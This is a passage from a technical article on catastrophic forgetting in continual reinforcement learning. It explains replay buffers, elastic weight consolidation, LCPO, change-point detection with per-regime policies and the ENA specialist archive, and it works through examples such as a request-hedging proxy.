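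Within each band, reservoir sampling keeps a representative selection when space is short. A separate portion of recent data helps the agent learn new conditions. An engineer who cannot say in advance which contexts matter can use ARROW's equal split between recent data and a reservoir, which needs no labels but will gradually lose rare regimes.

Stored samples can also become inaccurate. If the operator installs faster servers, last month's midday data no longer describe how the queues behave. Discarding the oldest samples would eventually remove these data, but it would also remove the data from the annual sale. Alyahya and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues that instead discards stored samples that closely resemble newly observed states. New midday data then replace old midday data, and the sale data remain. The sale data still describe the old servers,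 however, so the engineer should refresh them in a simulator or give them less weight.

A test of the final choice should include the longest absence the system will face, several returns, and probes throughout. Plotting each regime's share of the buffer on the same chart as its probe score shows whether the two fall together. If they do, the buffer is too small or the sampling is wrong. If the score falls while the share stays constant, as with the full-cycle buffer in the dungeon, more storage is unlikely to help.

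The amount of stored data an algorithm needs also depends on how it uses the data. The constrained method of Hamadanian and colleagues (2024) uses stored situations only to check that an update leaves the policy's behaviour in them nearly unchanged, and does not learn from old rewards. In the wind experiments, it worked about as well with 500 stored samples as with 200,000.

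## Limiting how far new training can change old behaviour

Replay protects an old behaviour by continuing to train on it. This doesn't suit on-policy methods such as PPO and A2C, whose gradients are correct only for fresh data. An on-policy agent can instead train only on new data and limit how much each update changes its behaviour under other input conditions. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by limiting changes to the network's weights, while Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO), the constrained method that recovered almost instantly in the grid, limits changes to the network's outputs.

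### A penalty on important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). When training in one regime ends, the agent records its weights $\theta^*$. For each weight it also records a number $F_i$, which estimates how strongly the behaviour in that regime depends on the weight. In the next regime it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

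The first term is the ordinary loss in the new regime. The second pulls each weight back towards its old value, more strongly for weights that mattered more to the old behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of this pull.

$F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) computes it by squaring the gradients of the log-likelihood and averaging over the data. For a policy, that is

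$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

averaged over situations from the old regime and the actions that the policy chooses in them. A weight with no effect on those choices has $F_i = 0$ and can move freely. In that paper's image-classification experiments, 200 samples gave a stable estimate, but a policy that meets more varied situations may need more.

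The squared gradients come from KL divergence, the measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $F_{ij}$ are the entries of the full Fisher matrix. EWC keeps only the terms with $i=j$. A network with 100,000 weights would otherwise need a matrix of ten billion entries.

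For example, training the three-weight policy at night to a logit of 4, with $k=2$, leaves its weights at 1.6 (shared), 0.8 (night only) and 0 (midday only). Their Fisher values are 0.071, 0.018 and 0. If $\lambda$ is very large, midday training can move only the midday-only weight, which falls to −7.2. The policy then learns the midday behaviour, with a logit of −4, while the night logit stays at 4.

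But fixing the shared weight slows learning. An unprotected gradient step moves the midday logit through both the shared weight and the midday weight. With the shared weight fixed, each step has only a fifth of the effect, so the policy needs five times as many steps. In general, the learning speed falls to a fraction $1-\rho$ of what it was, where $\rho$ is the overlap between the regimes. The slowdown is therefore greatest when the regimes overlap most, which is also when the policy most needs protection.

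A smaller $\lambda$ lets the shared weight move. The midday gradient on that weight is never larger than 0.5, so the night logit can fall by at most $1/(\lambda F_1)$, or about $14/\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, the policy still hedges at night with a probability of at least 0.93. With $\lambda=1$, the bound is too loose to guarantee that the policy still hedges at night.

The $\lambda$ needed for that guarantee grows as the policy becomes more certain of its night behaviour, because the Fisher values are proportional to $p(1-p)$, which shrinks with certainty. Had night training continued to a logit of 6, the values would be about seven times smaller, and the engineer would need a $\lambda$ about seven times larger for the same guarantee. The Fisher values measure only the effect of small weight changes, which do almost no harm to a very confident policy, so they don't show that a large change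 would reverse the behaviour.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness in their own method. They trained an agent on one Atari game, Breakout, and added random noise to its weights while it played. Noise that spared the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the values partly reflect importance. They also added noise only to weights that should not affect the output at all according to the Fisher estimate. This also did damage, so the estimate had wrongly marked some weights as unimportant. In their main Atari experiment, an agent with EWC learned many games in sequence without catastrophic forgetting but scored lower than ten separately trained networks would have.

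### Several regimes, and the parking agents

With more than two regimes, EWC adds one penalty for each earlier regime, so the agent has to store a set of weights and a set of Fisher values every time. The online version keeps a single running total:

$$F^{\text{total}}_T = \gamma_{\text{EWC}}\,F^{\text{total}}_{T-1} + F_T.$$

It also keeps only the most recent weights $\theta^*$ as the anchor, so memory use stays constant however many regimes arrive. The factor $\gamma_{\text{EWC}}$ reduces the influence of old regimes. After three more regimes, a regime's Fisher values are scaled to 73% of their original size if the factor is 0.9, and to 0.1% if it is 0.1.

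Because the online version has only one anchor, after the second regime it keeps the weights that mattered in the first regime close to their current values, which may already be wrong for the first regime. The penalty then preserves any forgetting that occurred during the second regime.

Nolle and colleagues tried the online version on PPO in the parking tasks. The table lists their results from most to least forgetting.

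| $\lambda$ | $\gamma_{\text{EWC}}$ | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No EWC | – | 0.058 | −0.904 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.031 | −0.820 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.067 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.062 | −0.813 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.062 | −0.773 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.764 |

At best, EWC cut the loss of success on earlier tasks from 90 percentage points to 76, a reduction of about 15%, so the agent still failed at them most of the time. Backward transfer differed little between settings, even though $\lambda$ varied by a factor of 20. Nolle and colleagues averaged a handful of runs and give no spread, so these small differences may be due to chance.

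They suggest that a larger $\lambda$ makes new tasks harder to learn, because forward transfer fell to 0.031 at $\lambda=10$. A larger $\lambda$ must have some such effect, as the three-weight policy shows, but forward transfer is a poor way to detect it because it measures the score on a task before the agent has trained on it. The score at the end of each task's own training would show directly how much the penalty had impeded learning.

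Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma, because an agent needs stability to keep old behaviour and plasticity to learn new behaviour. Nolle and colleagues cite a 2019 robotics paper by René Traoré and colleagues, who also struggled to find EWC settings that prevented forgetting but still let the agent learn. In the parking study, a stronger penalty might have protected earlier skills, but it would also have made the apparent bias from early parallel parking harder to correct.

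These results show that an engineer can't add EWC with ordinary settings and assume it will prevent forgetting. They don't prove that EWC can't protect PPO, because they cover only five settings on one family of tasks, and the right $\lambda$ may be well above 10 if the agents were very confident.

### Why one averaging rate does not suit every pattern

The versions above need to know when a regime ends, because that is when the agent records its weights. Traffic that drifts gives no such moment. The obvious substitute is to update the anchor and the Fisher values continuously as moving averages:

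$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \beta\,\bar\theta + (1-\beta)\,\theta, \qquad \bar F \leftarrow \beta\,\bar F + (1-\beta)\,F.$$

These averages cover roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ updates. Hamadanian and colleagues used an online form of EWC as one of the baselines for LCPO, and they argue that no single rate works for every pattern of change.

The grid's schedule gives a sense of how bad the compromise can be. The centre was safe for 4,000 epochs and then a trap for 12,000. Suppose the averages update once per epoch, starting from the untrained weights, and let $y = \beta^{4000}$. When the trap finally disappears, the share of the anchor that comes from the safe phase is

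$$(1-y)\,y^3.$$

The safe phase has little weight in the average when $\beta$ is low, because the trap phase overwrites it, and also when $\beta$ is high, because the average changes too slowly to absorb much of it. Its share peaks at 10.5%, when $y=0.75$. The trap phase then supplies 58% of the anchor and the untrained weights supply 32%, three times the share of the safe behaviour that the penalty is supposed to protect.

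That best rate averages over about 14,000 epochs. If the modes alternated every ten epochs, that rate would be far too slow, because the penalty would pull the policy towards its untrained weights for thousands of epochs. An average over 100 epochs would cover both modes several times, but on the original schedule it would retain nothing of the safe phase by epoch 16,000. An engineer who knows the schedule can choose a rate for it, but the production traffic at the proxy followed no single schedule, and jumped, drifted and cycled in the same record.

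### One LCPO update, step by step

LCPO stores old situations, not old weights, and checks what the policy does in them. The buffer needs only pairs of state and context.

Suppose it is midday at the proxy. The agent first acts with its current policy and collects a fresh batch of experience, as A2C would. It then draws pairs from the buffer and keeps as anchors those whose context is far enough from the contexts in the fresh batch. At midday, these are mostly night-time pairs. If no stored pair is far enough away, the update goes ahead without anchors.

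Next, the agent computes the policy gradient $v$ from the fresh batch alone, so it needs no correction for old data. The agent then looks for the weights that most improve the current objective $J$ within two limits:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta;\,\text{fresh}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{KL}}(\theta_{\text{old}},\theta;\,\text{anchors}) &\le c_{\text{anchor}},\\
D_{\text{KL}}(\theta_{\text{old}},\theta;\,\text{fresh}) &\le c_{\text{recent}}.
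\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before this update, and each $D_{\text{KL}}$ is an average over the corresponding pairs. The first limit preserves the night-time behaviour, and the second stops the midday behaviour from changing too abruptly, a precaution also used in other policy-gradient methods.

To find a direction, the agent uses the same approximation that underlies EWC. Near the current weights, the KL divergence on the anchors is approximately $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top A \Delta$, where $A$ is the Fisher matrix for the anchor pairs. The best direction within that limit is $A^{-1}v$. A network's $A$ is far too large to store or invert, so the agent solves $Ax = v$ by conjugate gradient, which needs only the product of $A$ with one vector at a time. Automatic differentiation computes each product without constructing $A$.

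The result is approximate because the KL divergence is not exactly quadratic, so the agent tries the step, measures both divergences, and shrinks the step until both limits hold. It then adds the fresh pairs to the buffer.

In the three-weight policy, the anchors are night pairs and the midday gradient points along $(-2, 0, -1)$. Removing the part that would change the night logit leaves

$$(-0.4,\; 0.8,\; -1).$$

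A step in this direction lowers the shared weight, raises the night weight to compensate, and lowers the midday weight. The night logit changes by $2(-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$ and the midday logit by $2(-0.4) - 1 = -1.8$. Four such steps take the weights from $(1.6, 0.8, 0)$ to $(0, 4, -4)$, which gives logits of 4 at night and −4 at midday.

EWC with a very large $\lambda$ can't make this kind of change, because its diagonal penalty fixes the shared weight and the night weight separately, even though the night behaviour depends only on their combination. For the same gradient, fixing the output leaves $1-\rho^2$ of the original learning speed, or 36% here, while fixing the weights leaves 20%. LCPO also rescales its steps to fit the limits, so these percentages don't predict how fast it learns in practice, but they show why restricting outputs limits learning less than restricting weights.

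The methods also differ in that EWC calculates importance once, at the end of a regime, while LCPO recalculates it at every update. If the night policy starts to become less certain, LCPO's anchor limit allows smaller changes to the night logit. With a limit of 0.0001, for example, the logit could move by 0.11 in one update when the hedging probability is 0.98, but by only 0.03 when it is 0.5.

The anchor limit applies to each update separately, so small changes can accumulate. At that same limit, about 90 updates that all pushed the night logit down as far as allowed would lower the hedging probability from 0.98 to 0.5. Real updates should do much less damage because their direction is chosen to avoid changing the anchors. The damage could still add up over a year of training, so the engineer needs probes to check whether the behaviour is drifting.

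Replacing the hard limit with a penalty on the same divergence would avoid conjugate gradient altogether, but Hamadanian and colleagues tested such a version and found it weaker. Part of the reason is probably that the gradient of the KL divergence is zero before the policy has moved, so the penalty has no effect on the first gradient step.

### What the agent has to see

LCPO needs no regime labels. It only checks whether the context of each stored pair differs enough from the current one. It doesn't need the number of regimes, when one began or which one has returned, all of which matter to methods that detect change points and keep a policy for each regime. Mistakes are also less harmful, because if the distance test misses some night-time pairs, the remaining ones can still protect the policy's night-time behaviour.

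*Locally Constrained Policy Optimization for Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Input-Driven Environments* criticised earlier methods in its 2023 version because they needed task labels, which are often unavailable, or relied on off-policy training, which can be unstable. In the published abstract, it also criticises "brittle regularization heuristics", a description that fits EWC.

LCPO needs a visible context because the agent can't select anchors unless it can tell old conditions from current ones. Also, if the policy's inputs are the same in both regimes, no update can change its behaviour in one and preserve it in the other. The three-weight policy approaches this case as $\rho$ approaches 1, and the permitted learning speed, $1-\rho^2$, goes to zero. With a hidden context, an anchor limit would therefore either stop the policy from learning or, if the distance test found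 no anchors, leave its old behaviour unprotected.

The engineer also has to choose a distance measure and a threshold. Suppose the context consists of a request rate in the hundreds per second and an average job size in megabytes. Plain Euclidean distance would depend almost entirely on the rate, so a switch from small jobs to large ones at the same rate would produce no anchors. Dividing each quantity by its usual variation would fix that problem. A context such as time of day needs a circular measure, since 23:59 and 00:01 are two minutes apart.

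The threshold determines which behaviour may change. If the current rate is 900 requests per second and the threshold is 300, the agent anchors its behaviour at rates below 600 and above 1,200, and its behaviour at 700 can drift. With a threshold of 50, the anchors would include situations so similar to the current ones that the policy could hardly improve.

### Wind, a robot arm and request delays

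Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on the five wind-disturbed control tasks and on the simulated proxy. They report that it did better than a variety of baselines and about as well as a "prescient" agent, one trained offline on all the contexts.

On the proxy's first workload, LCPO's average tail latency was between 1,048 and 1,076 across the three distance thresholds tested, a difference of less than 3%. Average tail latency was 1,716 for A2C, 1,701 for double DQN and 984 for the best policy trained offline. LCPO therefore closed between 87% and 91% of the gap between A2C and the offline policy.

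LCPO did better than A2C on average, but this advantage is less certain because A2C's confidence range is wide. The range extends down to about 1,006, below all three LCPO results, so some A2C runs may have done about as well as LCPO. LCPO's advantage over double DQN, which had a much narrower range, is clearer.

On the second workload, LCPO performed only slightly better than A2C, or no better. Anchoring can help only to the extent that forgetting hurts performance, and forgetting may have hurt A2C little on this workload. Before adopting LCPO, an engineer could check how much forgetting matters by comparing the online A2C agent with one trained on mixed data.

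Reacher, where a simulated arm has to bring its tip to a target, is a clear exception among the wind tasks. Double DQN and online EWC both beat LCPO there on every wind pattern. Double DQN also beat A2C by a wide margin, so it may have succeeded more because it learns the task well than because it remembers well. The EWC result is harder to reconcile with the criticism that EWC is brittle. However difficult its averaging rate is to choose, EWC was the better of the two protective methods on this task.

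The evidence supports LCPO as a strong method only when the context is visible and an on-policy learner already suits the task. Nolle and colleagues did not test LCPO in the parking study, so that study can't show which of the two methods is better.

The small buffer is a more practical advantage. It is plausible that 500 stored pairs did about as well as 200,000 in the wind tasks, because the pairs are only needed to check whether an update would change the policy's behaviour. A modest sample can be enough for that if it covers the range of old contexts. For a proxy with about 34 state measurements, 500 states contain about 17,000 numbers, whereas online EWC on a network of 100,000 weights stores 200,000 numbers.

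The buffer still has to cover rare contexts. If a sale occupies 1% of the year and the agent fills a 500-pair buffer at random, the buffer would hold about five pairs from the sale on average, and about 0.7% of such buffers would hold none. The engineer can avoid this by reserving space for rare contexts, as with a replay buffer.

### Preserving the wrong behaviour

EWC and LCPO both preserve old behaviour regardless of whether it was good. If the policy hedges with probability 0.6 at the end of a short night, both methods protect that behaviour, whereas replay could keep improving it at midday from stored rewards. Poole and colleagues' penalty on changes to stored value estimates did similar harm when an agent had learned a task badly.

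The correct behaviour for a regime can also change while that regime is absent. Suppose new servers make stalls so rare that duplicates only waste work, so waiting becomes correct at night as well as at midday. In the three-weight policy with $k=2$, unprotected midday training would happen to help by lowering the night logit to −1.76. The policy would already wait at night with probability 0.85 and would need only 4 more time units to reach 0.9. A perfectly protected policy would still have a night logit of 4 and would need 76 units to reach the same probability.

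When night returns, an agent trained with LCPO can correct its behaviour, though slowly, because night-time contexts are now current and it stops using night pairs as anchors. Under EWC, the penalty for moving away from the old weights remains. With $\lambda=10$ and exact gradients, the pull towards those weights balances the weak gradient at a logit of about 3.75, and the policy keeps hedging with probability 0.98 however long the night lasts. Dropping the penalty for whichever regime is active would prevent this, but that requires a regime label and a separate record for each regime, and online EWC has neither.

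LCPO's buffer stores pairs individually, so if each pair is dated, an operator who knows when the upgrade happened can delete those from before it and let what the policy learns at midday carry over to the night. Online EWC merges all regimes into one total, so the operator can only discard the entire total or wait for it to decay.

Limiting change also does not make behaviour safe. If the old policy sent too many duplicates during a surge, both methods would preserve that behaviour. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) addresses this related problem with LILAC+, a method that builds safety constraints from the context it detects and the context it predicts. Some constraints apply to the policy as a whole, and others to individual actions before the agent takes them. At the proxy, the first kind might limit the average number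 of duplicates over an hour, and the second might block a duplicate when the queues are already full. Such constraints could be combined with an anchor limit, but unlike LCPO, they require the agent to identify the current context well enough to choose the right constraint, and to anticipate the next context.

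## Detecting the regime and keeping a separate policy for each

An agent that can reliably identify the current regime can keep a separate policy for each one. This avoids forgetting without constraining the agent's updates, because midday training never changes the weights that control night-time behaviour. The grid's table worked the same way, because each mode had its own rows. The protection lasts only while the detector identifies the regime correctly, because otherwise the agent loads and trains the wrong policy.

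### One policy and one exploration phase per regime

The study of the simulated proxy is the main test of this approach, and its first version is *Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022). The agent identifies the current regime from a few measurements, then loads the policy for that regime or creates one if the regime is new. When it creates a policy, it first explores, trying good and bad actions to learn their results. From then on, it trains only the policy in use.

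Exploration has to start again for each new regime. In the hedging experiments, an entropy bonus made the A2C policy explore, and the bonus fell from 0.1 to zero over 5,000 epochs. An agent that went through this schedule only once had almost stopped exploring when later workloads appeared, and it failed on them, while an agent that restarted the schedule for each new workload found a good policy for all three. Hamadanian and colleagues also tried exploring a little all the time, but in their initial experiments this gave poor policies and was hard to tune.

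Learning one workload took about 6,000 epochs, or 728,000 decisions, which would take 4.2 days at two decisions a second. The agent should therefore save each regime's place in the exploration schedule and resume from there when the regime returns. Even then, a sale that lasts one day a year would not supply enough experience until its fifth year, so an engineer would need to train that policy in a simulator.

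### Change points and classifiers

A change-point detector looks for the moment when data stop matching what the current regime would produce. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running score:

$$S_t = \max(S_{t-1}, 0) + \log\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest measurement, $q$ is its distribution in the current regime, and $p$ is its distribution after a change. The score stays near zero while $q$ fits the measurements better, grows when $p$ fits them better, and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold.

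Suppose the measurement is a prediction error with a standard deviation of 1, and a switch moves its mean from 0 to 1. The score gains 0.5 per step on average, so it takes about 37 steps to reach a threshold of 18.4. If the switch moves the mean only to 0.2, the score gains 0.02 per step on average and takes about 920 steps. A lower threshold would catch small changes sooner but raise more false alarms. An alarm doesn't identify the new regime, so to recognise one that has returned, the agent has to compare the new data with a stored model of each earlier regime.

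A classifier assigns each set of measurements to a known regime, without needing to detect when the regime changed. Someone who knows the system chooses the measurements. For the proxy, Hamadanian and colleagues grouped the workloads by the arrival rate and size of jobs, then trained a classifier on the groups.

In the study's production records, traffic from a marketplace service changes smoothly, while traffic from its catalogue changes abruptly. A change-point detector suits the abrupt record, but the smooth one has no clear change points. A classifier can label either, because it uses only the current traffic. However, it can assign an unfamiliar regime to one of its existing groups, so it also needs a rule for rejecting data that fit none of them.

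The detector's features should come from the context, which the agent can't affect. Queue length depends partly on the agent's actions, so a detector that used it could mistake a policy that hedges more often for a new regime.

### Request hedging at two switching speeds

In the simulation, the proxy sent each request to the server with the shortest queue. One job in ten, unpredictably, took ten times as long as normal. The agent set the hedging timeout to keep tail latency low. Three workloads, each from an hour of production traffic, repeated in a fixed cycle. Hamadanian and colleagues acknowledge that this schedule is not very realistic, but it makes the effect of switching speed easy to isolate.

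They compared one policy with separate policies, and ran each with and without the workload features as inputs. On the slow schedule described earlier, where each workload lasted one full convergence time (about 4.2 days), separate policies clearly beat even a single policy with the features. On the fast schedule, where each workload lasted about six minutes, the single policy with the features did as well as separate policies, apart from a slight loss on one workload.

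Six minutes is about six training updates, so the fast schedule went through all three workloads about every 18 updates. The three-weight policy shows why this helps. With $k=2$, a small night update that raises the night logit by 5 units also wrongly raises the midday logit by 4. The next midday update lowers the midday logit by 5 and the night logit by 4. After both updates, the night logit is 1 unit higher and the midday logit 1 unit lower. Both behaviours have improved because the changes to the shared weight cancel, while the changes to the two regime-specific weights remain.

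On the slow schedule, thousands of consecutive updates come from the same workload. The features barely change during that time, so the network can't learn from the data that different feature values require different behaviour. No update corrects the shared weights until the next workload arrives, and by then the policy has already forgotten what it learned for other workloads. A policy that can see the regime doesn't have to make the compromise that Benad and colleagues describe, but the hedging result shows that it can still forget when regimes last a long time.

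On an ordinary day, the proxy's traffic changes at a rate between the two speeds. Twelve hours of night traffic is about 710 updates, or 12% of the convergence time, so neither result shows whether one policy would be enough. An engineer can check this by training a single policy on the real schedule and testing it on the inactive regime.

With fast switching, separate policies without the features as input did worse, because the classifier used slightly outdated measurements and sometimes loaded the wrong policy. Adding the features fixed this, since each policy also learned to handle the situations it received by mistake. Only separate policies with features did well at both speeds.

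Hamadanian and colleagues found that a detector error rate of 10% did not reduce performance. The two-action example suggests why. If a tenth of the night policy's training data mistakenly comes from midday, and the policy's inputs don't distinguish the two, the average gradient is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ times the correct one, so the policy still learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. This assumes that the errors are scattered. If the detector mislabelled several days of midday traffic in a row, training would overwrite the night policy just as it would overwrite a single policy.

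The 2022 study used A2C, three random seeds and very small networks. The effect of data order should carry over to newer on-policy methods, but the convergence time and the tolerance for detector errors may not.

### Five groups of video viewers

Hamadanian and colleagues repeated the test on video streaming, where a server sends each video in four-second chunks and chooses one of six bitrates for each. The reward for a chunk was

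$$q_t - |q_t - q_{t-1}| - \mu \times \text{(time stalled)},$$

where $q_t$ is the bitrate and $\mu$ sets the penalty for a video that pauses to load. The agent saw download times and bandwidths for the last nine chunks, as well as how much video the viewer had in reserve.

One policy serves everyone watching, so a regime here is a mix of viewers, such as children in the morning and adults at night. The experiment cycled through five artificial user groups that differed in average bandwidth, variation between users and stability within each connection. Its classifier used the average bandwidth and its variability at two time scales. Each group lasted one convergence time (3,000 epochs, or 1.47 million chunks). That is about 68 days of video for one viewer, but a service with 1,000 simultaneous viewers would collect it in under two hours.

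On this schedule, the separate policies performed about as well as policies trained in advance for each group, and better than a standard rule that picks the bitrate from the amount of buffered video. The single policy did poorly in every group and did not beat that rule. The test favoured the detector because the same five groups defined both the regimes and the classifier's labels. It doesn't show what would happen if a sixth kind of audience appeared.

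### How change-point detection fails

In their later study of LCPO, Hamadanian and colleagues (2024) ran a 2021 change-point method called MBCD on a smoothly varying context. MBCD learns to predict the next state and starts a new policy when its predictions become poor. When it was made slightly more sensitive, it marked 34 change points at places where nothing obvious had changed.

For example, suppose a simple detector raises an alarm whenever the context has moved a set distance since the last alarm, and the context rises and falls smoothly between −1 and 1, starting at −1. If the set distance is 2.1, the detector never raises an alarm. If it is 1.9, the detector raises one on every rise and every fall, so ten waves produce 20 alarms. No setting is correct, because the signal contains no separate regimes.

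MBCD's results also depended on chance. In some of the wind-disturbed control tasks, it launched from three to seven policies when only the random seed changed. Hamadanian and colleagues had capped the number at seven after the method kept creating policies without end, so the range could have been wider without the cap. They had also chosen its sensitivity using the test data from one task, an advantage no operator would have. In the hedging study, MBCD's default settings led to hundreds of models, and Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) raised its detection threshold from a default of 100 or 300 to 300,000.

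Each unnecessary policy leaves less data for the others. If a policy needs 4.2 days of a proxy workload's full traffic to learn, and a detector splits that workload evenly among three policies, each receives a third of the traffic and needs nearly 13 days.

MBCD trains its policies with SAC, so comparing it with plain SAC gives a rough idea of what the detector contributed. In the wind tasks, MBCD had the higher average return in 9 of 20 combinations of task and wind pattern. On the proxy's two workloads, its average tail latency was 1,701 and 678, compared with 1,854 and 644 for SAC. These results show little sign that detecting change points and adding policies helped.

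These results are evidence against automatic change-point detection when contexts drift, but not against keeping separate policies. Hamadanian and colleagues agree that change-point detection is well suited to an environment with two distinct modes, like the grid.

### The Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, November 2026) describes the Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent (ENA), which builds its collection of policies without labels. ENA keeps a population of small neural networks and improves them by mutation and selection instead of gradients. It searches harder when its performance drops. It also archives frozen copies of successful networks, called specialists, each filed under the physical conditions in which it succeeded.

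For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ENA fits a linear model of the dynamics in each set of conditions. It monitors the model's prediction errors with a form of CUSUM. When this raises an alarm, ENA collects 50 more steps and checks whether the current model still explains them. If not, it looks for a stored model that fits the new data almost as well as a freshly fitted one. If it finds none, it opens a new file.

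Vicco Zarate and Vicco trained ENA under three combinations of gravity and pole, named after Mars, Jupiter and Earth, for 500 episodes each. They then stopped training and tested it on those three combinations and two unfamiliar ones. An episode succeeded if the pole stayed up for at least 475 of 500 steps. The table gives averages over 30 runs for versions that used the harder search after failure.

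| Version | Success over all five tests | Mars return kept | Jupiter return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No archive | 63.3% | 58.1% | 75.4% |
| Archive without detection | 58.9% | 100.5% | 58.8% |
| Archive with detection | 83.2% | 101.5% | 97.4% |

Archiving good policies improved overall success only when the agent also recorded the conditions in which each one worked. But turning on detection also enlarged the archive and reset some of the agent's statistics after each change, so Vicco Zarate and Vicco don't attribute the whole gain to these records.

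The rule for choosing a specialist mattered about as much as the detector. The full system combined the detector's evidence with the returns that each specialist earned during the test. Every specialist started with an expected score of 1 in its own conditions, which counted as one observation. If a specialist then scored 0.2, its average fell to 0.6, and the agent would try another from the same file. A simpler rule always used the specialist with the highest stored score for the detected conditions. It succeeded in 59.2% of episodes and did worse than the full system in 29 of 30 runs. Another rule ignored the detector and used the specialist with the highest stored score overall, which succeeded in 53.8% of episodes. Neither simple rule did better than having no archive.

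One reason is that each stored score was relative to the agent's recent performance when the score was saved. A mediocre specialist saved early, when most results were poor, could outrank a better one saved later. Scores from retesting the specialists under identical conditions would be safer to compare.

The detector detected every real switch during training within a few episodes, but it also raised false alarms. It averaged 3.8 files for three sets of conditions. In an unfamiliar test with very high gravity, it reported an average of 16.4 changes, at most one of them real.

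In a separate comparison, ENA and three standard learners each trained for 2.5 million steps per set of conditions. By the end, ENA kept 98.6% of its Jupiter return, compared with 19.9% for DQN, 10.5% for a discrete version of SAC and 4.3% for PPO. The replay buffers of SAC and DQN held at most 100,000 steps, so they contained no Jupiter data after the Earth phase. All the learners still did as well on Mars as before, so their later learning conflicted with Jupiter but not with Mars. ENA's overall success rate was 83.9%, against 74.5% for the best of the other three, though PPO learned all three conditions faster than ENA.

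The same detector failed on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. In a benchmark with two real switches, it reported 26 changes on average and opened 22 files for three environments. Vicco Zarate and Vicco did not isolate the cause, but the detector reported more false changes when the robot's gait varied. They replaced it with a fixed test in which ENA resets the robot after each episode, plays the same 64-step sequence of movements and compares the response with earlier ones. This version met the benchmark's target in 29 of 30 runs. It would be hard to use at a live proxy, where nobody can reset the queues to play a test sequence.

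HalfCheetah also shows why retention can mislead: a strong policy that the agent has partly forgotten can still outscore a weak one it has fully retained. On average over the two environments they had left, ENA kept 116% of its earlier return and SAC kept 34%. But in one of them, SAC still scored 4,353 after losing half of its return, while ENA scored 2,000. In the other, ENA scored 2,417 and SAC scored 1,301.

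Vicco Zarate and Vicco do not claim that ENA beats other continual-learning methods, or that avoiding gradients is what prevents forgetting. They did not compare it with the most similar systems, such as MBCD. A more important limitation for deployed policies is that earlier conditions returned only in the final test, when the networks were frozen. The experiments therefore show that ENA can recall old behaviour, but not how it would perform if conditions switched repeatedly during learning.

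### What separate policies cost

Storing a separate policy for each regime takes little space at the proxy. The layer sizes that Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) list give the hedging policy fewer than 1,000 weights, so a hundred such policies with their critics would take less than a megabyte. A robot policy with 100 million weights would take about 400 megabytes per regime, so dividing conditions into many narrow regimes would require a lot of storage.

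The larger drawback is that policies learn little from each other. Learning seven regimes takes about seven times as much experience as learning one, even if most of the right behaviour is the same in all of them. Starting a new policy as a copy of an existing one can help if the two regimes require similar actions, but it can be worse than starting from scratch if they require conflicting ones, as in the two-action example. Copying the policy but resetting its final layer would keep the general features and remove most of its bias toward actions that are wrong in the new regime.

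Loading the wrong policy can also hurt performance. In one hedging example, a policy trained on a different workload had a tail latency 188% higher than the right specialist's in one workload and 38% higher in another. If the agent keeps training after the mistake, it can damage the stored policy. ENA prevents this by freezing its archived specialists, but a frozen specialist can't improve, so the agent has to find a better replacement.

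Like stored samples, a stored policy can go out of date if its regime is absent for a long time. If the operator installs faster servers between two annual sales, a classifier that uses only traffic data would still load last year's policy. A detector that predicts how the queues respond would be more likely to detect the change, but it might then classify the sale as a new regime and discard a policy that needed only small corrections.

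*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys agents that adapt by using a record of past experience instead of changing their weights. It identifies the same difficulty in these agents, since an accurate record may no longer support the current policy. When a regime returns, a short trial gives the agent some evidence of whether a stored policy still works. Lillo and Cheney keep a group of varied policies for each task and use such trials to choose a starting point for further training. Their agent is told when the task changes, but an operator could run the same check whenever a detector signals that an old regime has returned.

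## Whether language models trained by reinforcement learning forget in the same way

A large language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and its actions are pieces of text. After a model has learned to imitate huge amounts of writing, developers usually adapt it to particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the good ones more likely. Several studies find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the grid result, where A2C lost each behaviour while it learned the other.

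The two results are compatible. The grid run shows that an on-policy agent can forget. The language-model studies compare two training methods, and the one that causes less forgetting can still cause some. The starting points also differ. The grid agent began with random weights, so it could lose only what it had learned in its first 4,000 epochs. A language model begins with broad abilities, and getting better at chemistry questions rarely requires a different answer to a question about everyday life, whereas the two modes in the grid required different moves from the same cell. The starting model clearly matters, since the small network in *Simple Recipe Works* did forget under reinforcement learning.

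### Comparing the two training methods

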